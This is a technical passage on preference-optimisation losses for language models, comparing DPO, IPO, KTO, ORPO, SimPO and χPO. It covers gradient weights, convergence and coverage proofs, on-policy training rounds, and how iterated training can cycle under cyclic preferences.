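Azar and colleagues also report a four-answer example with a preference cycle, in which DPO chose an answer that beat one other answer 99% of the time but usually lost to the rest, while IPO chose the answer that beat all the others. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the exact optima of the two methods cannot differ in this way. At DPO's minimum, each answer's predicted average win rate matches the observed one, so DPO's implicit rewards rank the answers in the same order as IPO's. Some feature of the sampling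 or the training must therefore explain the result.

IPO has a unique optimum if μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same answers. Otherwise, as Azar and colleagues show, there can be infinitely many. If raters compare only A with B, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but leaves C's probability unconstrained, as in DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that IPO keeps the ratio of two answers' probabilities close to its reference value, but not the individual probabilities.

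A policy with zero IPO loss can also rank a pair in the wrong order. With beta at 0.1, the target is a shift of 5 in the log odds towards the preferred answer. If the reference policy favours the rejected answer by more than that, the trained policy still gives it the higher probability, according to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024). Yang and colleagues measured a wide spread of reference log odds, which suggests that such pairs are common.

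### Many losses, one margin

DPO and IPO both depend on the policy only through the margin m. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write such losses as the average of f(m), where f is a convex function from classification theory. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). IPO uses the squared loss, (m − 1/2)². Tang and colleagues write its target as 1 because their beta is twice the one used here. SLiC, without its supervised part, uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).

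For any such f, the policy that minimises the loss is provably the RLHF optimum for the reward function that minimises the same f on the same labels. Changing f therefore changes how the labels translate into rewards, but not the KL-penalised objective. As with DPO, the result applies to exact global minima and policies that can represent them.

The choice of f also determines how strongly a pair affects training. The table shows the gradient weight −f′(m), with margins in units of implicit reward. A positive weight widens the margin and a negative one narrows it. Multiplying a loss by a constant has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, so the weights are best compared down each column.

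| Margin | DPO weight | IPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 11 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −9 |

At a margin of 5, DPO still widens the margin, although each step is about seventy times weaker than at the start. IPO stops at a margin of 0.5 and reduces any larger one. The first row shows a drawback of the squared loss. On a badly misordered pair, IPO's weight is 11 times its starting value and has no upper limit, while DPO's is at most twice its starting value. If the pair is misordered because someone mislabelled it, IPO pushes the model strongly towards the wrong label.

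The same beta also has different effects in different losses. Near a margin of zero, Tang and colleagues approximate every smooth f by a linear term that widens the margin and a quadratic term that limits the widening. The strength of the second term relative to the first, f″(0)/|f′(0)|, is 0.5 for DPO and 2 for IPO as written here, so at equal beta IPO is four times as conservative. In their summarisation experiments, the squared loss did best with beta near 1 and most other losses with beta near 10, but peak quality was similar once they had tuned beta. Comparing DPO and IPO at the same beta therefore gives only weak evidence about which loss is better.

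No choice of f fully restores the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of a squared penalty on log ratios, averaged over the policy's own answers, but an offline loss averages a similar penalty over the answers in the data. In their training runs, the KL divergence and the offline penalty rose together when beta was large, but stopped rising together when beta was small and the policy had moved far from the reference policy.

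### KTO: learning from single answers

Paired comparisons are scarce, whereas many products already collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. KTO, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced to use this kind of feedback, needs only a prompt, an answer and a mark of good or bad. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\lambda_y - v(x,y)],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)-z\big) & \text{if good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(z-\hat r_\theta(x,y)\big) & \text{if bad}\end{cases}$$

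where λ_y is whichever of the weights λ_D and λ_U applies to the answer, and z is beta times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. This z equals the average implicit reward of the policy's own answers.

The form of KTO's loss comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, respond less to each further unit, and feel losses more strongly than gains. In experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the theory's power-law value function with the logistic function because the power law made training numerically unstable.

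*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* explains z, the KL term in its loss, by saying that if the model raises the reward of a good answer in a blunt way, the KL divergence rises too and the loss doesn't improve. This is only partly true of the training procedure. Because sampling from the policy is slow, KTO estimates z from mismatched prompts and answers in the same batch and sets it to zero if the estimate is negative. It then treats z as a constant when computing the gradient, so z changes how much weight each example gets but does not directly push the policy back towards the reference policy.

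An answer's gradient weight follows the slope of the logistic function, which is 0.25 when the implicit reward equals z, 0.20 when it is 1 above or below z, and 0.007 when it is 5 above or below. Examples that the policy already gets very wrong therefore have little effect on KTO training, whereas DPO weights them most. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that the influence of such extreme examples tends to zero, provided the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded. This protects against mislabelled data, but they acknowledge that it can also keep the policy from learning from hard but correctly labelled examples.

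Suppose KTO is trained on two answers, the first marked good 73% of the time and bad otherwise, and the second the reverse. When λ_D equals λ_U, opposite marks on an answer partly cancel, and the net update always raises the first answer's probability and lowers the second's. The updates do not balance at any finite gap, so continued training moves all the probability to the first answer. The same happens with a majority of 51%, at any beta. DPO would stop at a margin of 1 for the 73% majority. The shrinking weights and early stopping keep real runs away from this limit, but KTO's loss does not preserve the strength of a preference as DPO's does.

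Ethayarajh and colleagues treat this pull towards the majority as an advantage. They prove that when the reference policy strongly favours the minority's choice, DPO's optimum can still give that choice the higher probability, while a KTO update with equal weights favours the majority's choice. But RLHF's optimum can also favour the minority's choice, because the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference policy. KTO has a different objective here, and whether it is better depends on how much the developer trusts the reference policy.

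Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests of KTO support the shape of its value function more than the psychology behind it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the reference point z lowered scores by about four points on both hard reasoning tasks and school mathematics problems. Replacing the logistic function with its logarithm, which is closer to DPO, lowered them by 9.4 and 11.0 points, and using a straight line cut the reasoning score from 52.6 to 6.1. But the default settings leave out loss aversion. The researchers recommend giving good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones because greater sensitivity to gains generally worked better, whereas people tend to be more sensitive to losses.

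KTO can handle imbalanced data. With 90% of the good answers discarded and λ_D raised to 13.33 to compensate, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full pairs.

### ORPO: a penalty added to supervised training

ORPO merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a weakness of the supervised stage. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred answers alone, the probability of the rejected answers rose as well, because both kinds of answer share a subject and a style. Their remedy keeps the supervised loss and adds a mild penalty:

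$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log P(y_w)+\lambda\log\big(1+e^{\,o(y_l)-o(y_w)}\big)\Big],\qquad o(y)=\log\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}$$

Here P(y) is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, o(y) is the corresponding log-odds, and λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the larger models. The objective uses no reference policy, which halves the number of forward passes per batch.

The penalty compares odds, P/(1−P), whereas DPO compares probabilities. If P is 0.8 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the ratio of probabilities is 1.6 and the ratio of odds is 4. With odds, a smaller difference in P is therefore enough to make the penalty low. Hong and colleagues argue that the ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected answers too strongly in a model that had not yet adapted to the task.

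ORPO assumes that the preferred answers are good enough to imitate. Its supervised term rules out the absurd solution that DPO's loss permits in the three-answer example. If each answer is a single token, giving the preferred answer a probability of 0.001 produces a supervised loss of 6.9. However, ORPO can still push the policy to the opposite extreme. With one preferred answer per prompt, both terms of the loss approach zero as the probability of that answer approaches one, and there is no KL penalty to counteract this.

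Hong and colleagues found some sign of this concentration when they sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts. Answers from a 2.7-billion-parameter ORPO model had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the DPO version. The difference was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, with 0.90 for ORPO and 0.89 for DPO.

### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO's implicit reward differs from the quantity that guides generation. In their training data, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half the pairs after DPO. SimPO uses that average as the reward:

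$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big),\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

where a(y) is the average log-probability and |y| is the number of tokens. Beta only scales the reward here and is not the strength of a KL penalty. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 2.5, with a target margin γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With beta at 2 and γ at 1, the reward gap equals γ when the preferred answer's tokens are on average 1.65 times as probable as the rejected one's.

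Dividing by length matters because every additional token lowers an answer's total probability. Without the division, training has to inflate the probability of long sequences whenever the preferred answer is longer. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model produced long, repetitive text, and its win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate to 16.8%. Raising γ kept improving the ordering of held-out pairs, but beyond a certain point the model's answers got worse.

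SimPO's γ works differently from IPO's target, although Meng and colleagues liken the two. SimPO's gradient weight is σ(γ − gap), where gap is the reward gap. With γ = 1, the weight is 0.73 at a gap of 0, 0.5 at 1 and 0.018 at 5. Training slows after the gap reaches γ but never reverses, so unanimous labels still drive the gap towards infinity. When labels disagree, γ exaggerates the majority's preference. With γ = 1, a 73% majority produces a gap of 1.65, whereas the true Bradley-Terry gap is 1.

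### What dropping the reference policy gives up

Without a reference policy, ORPO and SimPO have no optimum that balances reward against KL divergence from a trusted starting point. Simply removing π_ref from DPO's loss would keep a weaker form of this balance, because it is the same as assuming a reference policy that makes every answer equally likely. The KL penalty then becomes a bonus for entropy, or variety. Ethayarajh and colleagues use this assumption in a version of KTO without a reference policy, which scored 6 points lower than standard KTO on school mathematics and 1 point lower on reasoning.

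SimPO's division by length breaks even this link. Take γ as zero, a policy that can be any distribution, and unlimited Bradley-Terry labels on every pair. The loss is then lowest when

$$\log\pi(y|x)=\frac{|y|}{\beta}\,\big(r(x,y)-c(x)\big)$$

where c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability depends on its reward and its length, and the starting model has no influence at all. A fluent answer and a garbled one of equal length would be equally likely unless raters had compared them and the labels showed a difference.

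In practice, the starting model influences the result because training begins there and stops early. Meng and colleagues measured a fairly small KL divergence after SimPO and attributed this to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models. However, they measured it on preferred answers from held-out data, so the figure would not show drift towards answers outside the data. They also warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss with a degenerate model, although they saw no such collapse in well-tuned runs.

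### Richer labels and token-level losses

Other recent methods change the information in each label. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, train on rating gaps, which record how much better the preferred answer is. Without the gaps, DPO has to infer this from the share of raters who prefer each answer. They prove that their algorithms need less data than DPO to reach a given accuracy when the gaps are accurate, and that performance is robust to errors in the gaps.

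Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trains the policy to match graded labels, which are probabilities from a learned preference model. Zhang proves a tighter bound on the error for new data than for DPO with ordinary labels, because graded labels vary less. Graded labels also remove the infinite margin, since the optimal margin for a label of 95% is finite. However, the method needs a separate preference model, which direct methods were designed to avoid.

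*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces the token-by-token structure before applying the Bradley-Terry model, which moves the sum over tokens outside the logistic loss. DPO instead adds up the log ratios of all the tokens and then applies the logistic loss once. In the simplest case, two ten-token answers are compared once at each position. If one position contributes a margin of 10 and the other nine contribute nothing, DPO's loss is 0.00005 and the token-level loss is 6.2. If every position contributes 1, DPO's loss is unchanged and the token-level loss falls to 3.1. DPO can therefore fit a label by changing one decisive token, whereas the token-level loss favours separation throughout the answer. The paper's theoretical analysis shows that designers must distinguish an answer's token length from the feedback length.

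*TokenRatio* (2026) likewise applies a Bradley-Terry model at each step of generation. Both methods spread one judgement about a whole answer over its parts. This is reasonable if the two answers differ in quality throughout. But if the rejected answer is fine except for one wrong number, most of the token-level comparisons reflect no real preference and add only noise to training.

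## Proofs of convergence with fixed and with fresh data

Training succeeds if gradient descent reaches the minimum of the loss and that minimum is close to the target policy. More gradient steps help reach the minimum, but on a finite data set the minimum can be far from the target, and then only more labels or better-chosen ones help. The proofs below all keep the reference policy fixed and assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, so the target is the RLHF optimum for one true reward.

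### How fast gradient descent approaches the minimum

The simplest case is a log-linear policy. It describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers, the features ψ(x, y), and gives it a probability proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). Training adjusts only the weights θ. The margin is then a linear function of θ, so minimising DPO's loss amounts to logistic regression, a convex problem. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, prove that the loss L satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition:

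$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\,\big(L(\theta)-L^*\big)$$

for some positive μ, where L* is the lowest loss. The slope can be small only where the loss is already close to its lowest value, so gradient descent cannot stall on a plateau. With a suitable step size, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess loss. Mathematicians call this linear convergence, although the error falls exponentially with the number of steps.

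For DPO with n preference pairs, the squared error in the weights after t steps is at most of order (1/β)(1 − β/n)^t. With β = 0.1 and 10,000 pairs, and ignoring constants, this bound takes about 69,000 steps to halve, and each step uses the whole data set. Real training may be much faster, so the theorem is more useful for guaranteeing eventual convergence than for predicting training time.

The guarantee also concerns only the policy that minimises the loss on the data set, which may not be the target policy. Nika and colleagues measure the error only along feature directions in which the compared answers differ, so training can converge by this measure while the probability of an unrated answer remains undetermined. The proof also confines the weights to a ball of fixed radius, so the loss has a minimum even when all the labels favour the same answer. DPO's ordinary loss has no minimum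 in that case.

### Choosing which answers to compare

The choice of pairs affects how fast training converges. In this example, one pair has a true reward gap of 1, so raters choose the better answer 73% of the time. Training adjusts the margin directly, starting from zero. Each step adds 4 times the difference between the raters' win rate and the win rate implied by the current margin. The middle column shows the remaining error in the margin.

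| Step | Fixed weight | Weight matched to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0000004 |
| 4 | 0.00068 | 0.00000000000003 |

In the middle column, convergence is linear, and each late step leaves about 21% of the error. This is because the slope of the logistic function falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.197 at a margin of 1, so a multiplier of 4 is right at the start but about a fifth too small near the end. In the right-hand column, each step divides by the current slope instead of multiplying by 4, which makes convergence quadratic. Each error is about 0.23 times the square of the previous one, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at every step.

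With many answers, a developer can get the same effect by changing how often each pair appears. Dividing by the slope at margin m means multiplying by 2 + e^m + e^(−m), which is 4 at a margin of zero and 22 at a margin of 3. A suitable sampler draws some pairs uniformly. In the remaining pairs, it draws one answer with probability proportional to exp(r̂) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r̂), where r̂ is the implicit reward. This pairs apparently good answers with apparently bad ones more often, which makes up for the weak gradient on such pairs.

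Both rates require exact gradients and a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every answer. Neither condition holds for a language model, and sampling uniformly from all possible strings would produce almost only gibberish. Finite data also remove most of the benefit. With 1,000 labels on the pair in the example, the observed win rate has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, or about 0.07 in the margin. Both columns come close to that limit after one step.

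*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* (NeurIPS 2025) comes closer to the structure of a language model because it doesn't assume that the scores of different answers vary independently. It still proves linear convergence, and that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones. The unembedding in the title is a model's last layer, a matrix with one row per token that turns the final internal representation into token scores. For a task with the one-word answers "Yes" and "No", *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) shows that tracking the change in a single row of this matrix is enough to follow DPO's training.

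The convergence rate depends on the prompts and on the pattern of comparisons. The prompts affect it through the condition number of their embeddings, which is large when the embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The comparisons form a graph, with a point for each answer and a line between any two answers that raters have compared. The rate depends on this graph's algebraic connectivity, which measures how well connected the graph is, and on its maximum degree, the largest number of lines at any point.

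A chain of comparisons linking all the answers is enough to determine their relative rewards, but training on it is slow. For ten answers, the connectivity is 10 if raters compare every pair and about 0.1 if they compare only neighbours in a single chain. In the tabular case, the number of gradient steps grows roughly with the ratio of the maximum degree to the connectivity, which is 0.9 for all pairs and about 20 for the chain. If no comparison links an answer to the rest, the connectivity is zero and training cannot recover that answer's relative reward.

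Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compare an answer's true win rate against its sampled rivals with the win rate that the current policy implies. If the true rate is higher, the next gradient step raises the answer's implicit reward in proportion to the gap and to how often the answer appears in the data. For an answer with a true win rate of 90% and an implied rate of 60%, the increase is therefore ten times as large if the answer appears in 10% of the pairs instead of 1%. This supports collecting more good answers, and Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, likewise conclude that the quality of the preferred answers matters most. However, the formula omits the effect of one answer's update on similar answers, which can be large in a network with shared weights.

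### Coverage and the cost of offline data

With exact minimisation, the remaining error comes from having too few labels. For log-linear policies, Nika and colleagues find that DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective is of order d/(βn), where d is the number of policy features, so DPO needs more data when β is smaller. For RLHF the shortfall is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of reward features. Suppose both values of d are 100, β is 0.1 and constants are ignored. With 1,000 pairs, the shortfall is 1.0 for DPO and 0.32 for RLHF. The two are equal at 10,000 pairs, and at a million DPO's is 0.001 and RLHF's is 0.01.

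These formulas don't account for how well the data represent the answers that matter. Suppose an answer makes up 10% of the target policy's output but only 0.1% of the reference policy's. It will appear about once in 1,000 answers sampled from the reference policy, which is too rarely to judge its quality accurately. Most coverage coefficients are based on the ratio of these two probabilities, here 100, and a large coefficient means poor coverage.

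In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) define two coverage conditions. Global coverage bounds π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for every answer and every policy, while local coverage bounds it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, but RLHF with a bounded reward model needs only local coverage.

Their counterexample has three answers, and the reference policy gives the third zero probability. Suppose it gives the other two 0.5 each, and training learns their implicit rewards with only a small error, making both 0.1 too low. When beta is 1, each of these two answers is then about 10% less likely than it should be, and the missing 10% goes to the third answer. When beta is 0.1, the same error moves 63% of the probability there. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases, because the reference policy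 never gives that answer. IPO can fail in the same way.

If global coverage holds with constant C and the average squared reward error is ε, DPO's shortfall is at most of order C√ε. This bound is of little use for a language model. A softmax network gives every string some probability, so global coverage technically holds, but C is at least 10^470 because there are about that many possible 100-token answers.

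RLHF's advantage depends on the assumption that its reward model gives bounded scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF fails on the same counterexample if the reward for the third answer can grow without limit. They defend the assumption by saying that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards. With scores between −R and R, the RLHF policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β. But a policy within that limit can give a few answers far more probability than the reference policy does, so the local coefficient can also be very large.

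Their remedy for DPO, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), samples unlabelled answers from the current policy and uses them to apply the KL penalty that DPO's loss lacks. In summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The improvement required no new labels, so part of DPO's weakness on offline data comes from not constraining the policy's own output.

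Shared features can also make up for answers missing from the data. In another example from Song and colleagues, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Suppose raters compare only the last two and prefer the middle one. Training to a margin of 1 with beta set to 1 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the first answer, which no rater has seen, becomes more likely. Even the preferred answer loses probability. If the true reward is linear in these features, the first answer is the best and the extrapolation is correct. If it isn't, training may have made a bad answer more likely.

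### Why each round of fresh data helps the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies preference learning in which a labeller judges fresh answers during training. It uses log-linear policies and defines coverage through the variation in features. The coverage coefficient is large when the target policy's answers vary in ways that the sampling policy's answers rarely do.

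The first result is a limit for offline data. In the hardest cases, any method that learns from n pairs sampled from the starting policy has an error in its weights of at least order √(C/n), where C is the coverage coefficient. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes at least on the order of C/ε² labelled pairs. In one hard case, the starting policy makes one answer e^R times as probable as each of the others (about 22,000 times when R is 10), while the target policy spreads probability almost evenly. The useful comparisons involve rare answers, which the starting policy hardly ever produces.

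This limit applies to every way of using the labels, including fitting a reward model to the same pairs. PPO's fresh answers allow better control of the KL divergence but provide no new information about the raters.

On-policy DPO does collect new information, since the labeller judges a new batch of the current policy's answers in every round. The loss keeps the original reference policy throughout, because refreshing it every round would change the target. Kim and colleagues prove a bound that, with the constants gathered into a, has the form

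$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{a\,C(r_k)}{n}$$

Here r_k is the distance of the policy's weights from the target after k rounds, n is the number of pairs per round, and C(r) is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy within distance r of the target. A policy nearer the target produces answers more like the target's, so C(r) falls as r shrinks. The next batch of pairs is then more informative, so the policy moves even closer to the target.

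The following example sets a to 1 and C(r) to e^(2r), the general upper bound. Training starts at a distance of 5 and uses 2,000 pairs per round.

| Round | Distance before | Coverage coefficient | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 763 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 3.4 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.09 | 0.023 |

By the last round, coverage is nearly perfect and the batch size determines the remaining error, so further rounds barely help. If all 8,000 pairs had come from the starting policy, the same formula would give a distance of 1.7. In this illustration, with fewer than about 880 pairs per round, the bound after the first round exceeds the starting distance, so the proof no longer guarantees progress. Real coverage can be much better than the exponential bound, which would make the advantage of fresh data smaller.

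In the full theorem, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of R/ε, where R now limits the size of the weights. Each batch must exceed both the coverage coefficient C and R²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. Kim and colleagues describe the separation from offline training as exponential. This is true of the factor that multiplies coverage, which is 1/ε² offline and log(R/ε) on-policy, but on-policy training still needs on the order of R²/ε² labels whatever the coverage. If C is 10,000 and R is 10, again ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires a million pairs offline and about 46,000 on-policy. An error of 0.01 requires 100 million and 1 million. At high precision, the reduction in labels therefore levels off at a factor of C/R², which is 100 in this example.

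The analysis also suggests how to divide a limited number of labels among batches. Early batches should be large because coverage is poor, and the last should be large to make the result precise, but those in between can be smaller. Another algorithm draws half its pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to make the comparisons as informative as possible. It reaches the desired accuracy in two rounds, and the number of labels it needs doesn't depend on coverage. However, constructing this distribution requires solving an optimisation problem over all possible answers to every prompt, which is unrealistic for long text.

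Kim and colleagues tested the basic method on summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the on-policy version, a larger reward model labelled two new summaries per prompt in each of five rounds. The offline version trained for five passes over the pairs from the first round. Over five runs of each, the on-policy version made large gains, while the offline version levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. But the on-policy version also trained on five times as many distinct pairs. An offline run with equally many pairs from the starting policy would have shown how much of the gain came from better coverage and how much from extra data.

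They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a benchmark that adjusts for length. The win rate rose from 32.0% before training to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive on-policy rounds, and to 41.3% after three offline epochs. Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests were similar. These results agree with the prediction that fresh data help, but they don't test the predicted convergence rate, because a win rate doesn't measure the distance to the target policy.

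### A stronger penalty for offline training

Developers who cannot collect fresh labels can still make training more cautious about answers that the data cover poorly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for this. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 1% to an answer that has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a ratio of 10,000. The answer adds 100 to the average ratio but only 0.09 to the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio.

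That average is the coverage coefficient in their analysis. Apart from a constant shift and scale, it equals the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), combines both penalties, which requires only a small change to DPO's loss. With z standing for π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), it replaces DPO's implicit reward, β log z, with

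$$\beta\,(z + \log z)$$

and clips the difference between the two answers' values to a fixed range. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, and the added z makes large increases in probability expensive. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and beta is 0.1, the optimum under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as probable as the reference policy does. Under the combined penalty, the largest possible increase is of order 11.

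Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy that the data cover well. When beta is tuned for a comparison policy with coefficient C, χPO's reward falls short of that policy's by an amount of order √(C/n). The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent, even when the data cover the best policy well. Adding a supervised loss on answers from the reference policy, a common fix for DPO, does not give the same protection for general networks.

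But the best beta depends on C, which developers don't know. They can set beta without knowing C, with a shortfall of order C/√n. With C at 100 and a million pairs, this raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.1, ignoring other factors, one of which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

χPO also cannot recover information that the comparisons lack. If raters only ever compare A with B, its loss has near-minimal solutions that give almost all the probability to C, just as DPO's does. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the pairs come from the reference policy, so that C sometimes appears, and by limiting the range of implicit rewards.

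### Assumptions that language models break

Most of these proofs use linear features that stay fixed during training. A language model learns its features, so a weight update that corrects one answer can change the representation of another. The loss is then no longer convex in the weights, and gradient descent may not reach the best policy. Huang and colleagues allow more general policies, but they still assume that the network can represent the optimum and that training finds the minimum of the loss.

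Even in the linear setting, the constants are far too large to guide practice. For example, with 4,096 features, beta at 0.1 and R at 10, the one-round bound of Kim and colleagues requires almost 5 trillion pairs to guarantee a distance of 1. This figure assumes perfect coverage and the most favourable feature variation they allow, and it leaves out the logarithmic term. The proof explains why better coverage speeds up learning, but developers cannot use it to decide how many labels to buy.

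Exact minimisation is equally unrealistic. The theory of on-policy DPO assumes that each round ends at the exact minimum for its batch, but in practice developers make only one or a few passes over the data, with small random minibatches and a low learning rate. Stopping early can protect the policy from the degenerate solutions that one-sided labels lead to, but the guarantee for the next round no longer applies, because it depends on how close the previous round came to the minimum.

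Finally, the labels in every round must follow a Bradley-Terry model with the same reward. A group of people with changing views may violate this condition, as may a language model used as a judge. If the labels come from a reward model and always favour the higher-scoring answer, they lack the randomness DPO uses to infer the size of a reward gap.

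## Theory of repeated rounds: settling, cycling and collapse

The guarantees for fresh data assume that the original reference policy stays in place throughout and that every round's labels follow the same Bradley-Terry reward. But developers often use each new model as the reference for the next round, and raters' preferences may form a cycle. The policies can then never settle, or narrow to a single answer per prompt, even if every round reaches its own optimum.

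### Three settings and one update rule

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) treats repeated training as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule turns each round's policy into the next. It assumes unlimited labels and exact minimisation, so any instability comes from the repetition itself.

The developer controls three settings. The first, α, is how closely the reference policy tracks the current model. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 the latest model replaces it every round. The second, λ, is the share of on-policy data, with the remaining answers coming from a fixed source π₀ such as an older model. The third is the update strength s, which is the inverse of the KL penalty's strength, 1/β. (Chen and colleagues call it beta.) For a single prompt, the update rule is

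$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha \log \pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + s\,p(y \succ \mu_t) + \text{constant}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda \pi_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_0$$

Here p(y ≻ μ_t) is the answer's average win rate against answers drawn from the mixture μ_t, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. If one answer's win rate is 10 percentage points higher than another's, the update multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by about 1.1 when s is 1 and by about 2.7 when s is 10.

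This is IPO's exact optimum, except that the reference and the data source now depend on the previous round. The DPO version uses a fitted Bradley-Terry reward instead of the win rate.

### A preference cycle, worked through

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability ½ + a, and both the reference policy and the fixed data source treat the three answers equally. An even split is then a fixed point, because every answer wins exactly half its comparisons against it. If the policy starts slightly off this point, each round rotates the deviation and multiplies its size by about

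$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 s^2 \lambda^2}{3}}$$

When this exceeds 1, the deviation grows and the policy keeps oscillating. Chen and colleagues also prove that the policy converges from any starting point if

$$\alpha + \frac{s\lambda}{2}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\| < 1$$

where P is the table of win rates and the norm is the largest factor by which the table, less ½ in every cell, can stretch a vector. For this cycle the norm is a√3. The table gives the resulting limits on sλ when a is 0.3, so that each answer beats the next 80% of the time.

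| α | IPO converges from anywhere below | IPO oscillates above | DPO oscillates above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.85 | 5.77 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.92 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 2.52 | 0.63 |
| 1 | no guarantee | 0 | 0 |

Between IPO's two limits, the policy settles if it starts close enough to the even split, but the theorem does not guarantee this for distant starting points. When α is 1, any positive update strength makes the even split unstable.

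The next table follows IPO with a fixed reference and fully on-policy data, starting from probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 for A, B and C. The middle column uses a beta of 0.33 (s = 3), and the last column uses a beta of 0.1 (s = 10).

| Round | A, B, C with s = 3 | A, B, C with s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.30, 0.36 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.32, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.17, 0.43, 0.40 |
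| 3 | 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.32, 0.56, 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.77, 0.12, 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.13, 0.02, 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.01, 0.86, 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.85, 0.14, 0.01 |

With the stronger update, the policy eventually cycles through C, B and A indefinitely. From round 5 on, each new policy beats the previous one in about 69% of comparisons. A developer who tested each model only against its predecessor would conclude that the models were steadily improving, even though each is almost the same as the one from three rounds earlier.

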